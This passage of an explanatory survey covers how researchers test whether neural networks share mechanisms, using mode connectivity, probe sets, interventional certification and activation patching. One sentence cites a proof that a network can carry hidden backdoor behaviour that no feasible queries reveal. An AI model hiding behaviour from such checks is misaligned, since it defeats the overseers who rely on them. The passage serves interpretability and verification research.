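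Loss stayed low along lines between the models that did best on HANS, and along lines between the models that did worst. Lines from one group to the other usually crossed a barrier. When the researchers clustered the models by convexity gap, the smaller cluster behaved as if each sentence were an unordered set of words, while the larger one used sentence structure. They found a similar split among models trained to recognise paraphrased questions. Models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training continued.

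The convexity gaps were measured on ordinary MNLI examples, so the weights contained information about behaviour on HANS that MNLI accuracy barely showed. But the two clusters also differed somewhat in MNLI performance, so the HANS examples were not the only inputs that revealed a difference.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) made networks that relied on different cues. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 images, 80% of which had a small box added in a position that revealed the correct class. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes, using several methods. These included ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate and connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately created a barrier between the old and new weights and made the network represent images similarly with and without boxes. The table gives the accuracies.

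| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% | 70.0% |
| Box in a random position | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Box kept, picture replaced at random | 90.9% | 9.7% |

The two networks are equally accurate on images without boxes. The other images show that the first still relies on the box whenever there is one, and that the second ignores it.

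Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. This defines similarity by behaviour, so two networks that detect shapes by different internal computations could count as similar. They conjecture that networks are dissimilar if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after reordering their units. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and their experiments with larger networks support it.

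The absence of a barrier does not guarantee a shared mechanism, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. In a linear system, for example, the average of any two exact solutions is also exact, whatever cues they use. A barrier doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either, because the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many barriers to statistical artefacts that researchers can correct. The method also works best on networks with a common starting point, because separately trained networks usually need their units aligned first, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes.

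### Recurrent networks outside their training range

Some tasks have a natural range that an analyst can extend. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 small recurrent networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses, "Ready" and "Set", between 20 and 50 time steps apart. It then had to produce a "Go" pulse after the same interval.

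All the networks learned the task, but they behaved differently on intervals outside the training range. After a long enough wait, some produced "Go" before "Set" arrived. These networks followed the same path of hidden states after either pulse, and "Set" only moved them to an earlier point on the path. Others entered a repeating cycle of hidden states before "Set" arrived.

To classify the networks, Turner and colleagues simulated each one for a long time and reduced its behaviour to a small graph of states and transitions. Four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks. Hidden activity on the training intervals predicted the type better than chance, but often failed to distinguish the two most common types, which differ only in what happens after the "Go" pulse.

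These results seem to conflict with those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found similar fixed points in networks of many designs. Turner and colleagues also examined one of the earlier study's tasks, in which a network adds up one signal while ignoring another. Networks trained on it differed only in degree. They suggest that the results differ because the earlier tasks required a meaningful output at every moment, while their own required one only at the end, which leaves networks more freedom before then.

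Ordinary training favours some solutions over others, so the four types don't cover every possible solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised new networks when their activity resembled that of earlier ones. The new networks solved the same kinds of task without fixed points, and some did better on difficult inputs outside the training range.

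### What differences and agreement prove

If a rule fixes the output for every input, two networks that give different outputs for even one input can't both be following it exactly. But networks make occasional mistakes, so the difference needs to be systematic to show that they follow different rules. If one network chooses the texture in 90 of 100 conflict images and another in only 5, mistakes alone can't reasonably explain the difference.

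Agreement on a finite probe set can't prove that two networks follow the same rule, because they may differ on an input outside it. If two networks agree on 10,000 images drawn at random from one distribution, the analyst can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of images from that distribution, but this limit doesn't apply to images from other distributions.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which the ink colour matched the size of each number. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, so that shape and colour could conflict, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answers in 26% of cases. A rule based entirely on colour would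 differ from the shape-based answers equally often.

More images with matching colours would not help. Suppose that rules P and Q fit every observed image but disagree on 26% of the edited ones. Where they disagree, a prediction can match at most one of them, so any set of predictions must disagree with at least one rule on 13% or more of the edited images. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for any method that observes without intervening.

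Their alternative starts with a list of candidate rules. It repeatedly selects an edit on which the remaining candidates disagree, checks the network's response and discards the candidates that predicted it wrongly. The process stops when no permitted edit can separate the remaining candidates, which took an average of 13.6 edits per image. If the true rule was on the original list, every remaining candidate must agree with it on all the permitted edits.

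The guarantee can fail if the list of candidate mechanisms is incomplete. For example, some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of the resulting false guarantees. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a network can have hidden behaviour that no feasible set of queries reveals.

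An analyst who has no candidate rules can search for inputs that make two networks disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) starts with random noise and gradually changes the image until the networks classify it differently. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) used a similar approach to compare six models of how people judge the similarity of faces. Pairs of faces selected to make the models disagree identified a best model, while random and systematically chosen pairs did not.

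Test inputs selected because networks disagree on them are useful for finding differences but exaggerate the size of those differences. Most pairs of networks probably disagree on some image, so distances measured on these inputs don't show how far apart the networks are in normal use. Inputs that separate two particular networks may also fail to separate others.

### Testing mechanisms by changing activations

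Two networks can give the same outputs on every input and still work differently inside. Testing a claim about mechanism therefore requires an intervention, which means changing activations inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple intervention that sets a hidden unit to zero. Méloux and colleagues used another, which gives units the values they would have for a different input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this an interchange intervention, and others call it activation patching.

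Suppose an analyst believes that a group of units in S1 carries the animal's outline. The analyst runs S1 on an elephant outline filled with cat fur and saves the group's activations, then runs S1 on an ordinary cat and inserts the saved activations. If the probability of "elephant" rises from 0.05 to 0.85, the intervention has an effect of 0.80. The two pictures have the same texture, so the effect can't come from units that carry texture. If the first picture were an ordinary elephant, either outline or texture could have caused the effect.

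The analyst can calculate interchange intervention accuracy over many pairs of pictures. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as the share of interventions that give the output the proposed algorithm predicts.

To find out whether clusters on a map correspond to mechanisms, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Choose networks at random from one cluster and from several others, keeping their accuracy and training as similar as possible.
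2. Study one network, identify the units that seem to carry a particular feature, and write down what should happen when their activations change.
3. Use the same search procedure to find corresponding units in the other networks.
4. Perform the interventions on new inputs and calculate the accuracy for each network.
5. Repeat the interventions on random groups of units of the same size as a control.

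If the accuracy is 90% within the original cluster, 40% in the others and 5% for the random groups, the cluster probably reflects a shared mechanism. If it is 90% in every cluster, the clusters must differ in some other way. If accuracy varies widely within the original cluster, closeness on the map doesn't reliably indicate a shared mechanism. Low accuracy in another network is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed the right units. High accuracy isn't conclusive either, since *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes interventions that produce the predicted output through a different pathway.

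*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) took pairs of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, some combining a good performer on HANS with a poor one, and fed one model's hidden activations into the other's later layers. This tests whether the two models' representations are interchangeable, but doesn't identify the computation that produced them.

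Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, came closer to the full test. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, then check whether a model's representations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, giving a score of 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

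The first test of the method used transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six algorithms written for this task, with 100 models of each, all at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count.

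Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models, another family of language models, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which the researchers could not fully explain.

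These experiments used interventions to create the variants, not to test what particular units do. The groups were known algorithms and model families rather than clusters on an output map. An output map of the 600 list-checking models would be an easy next step. If it mixed the sorting and counting models, the scores would reflect a difference in mechanism that the map did not show.
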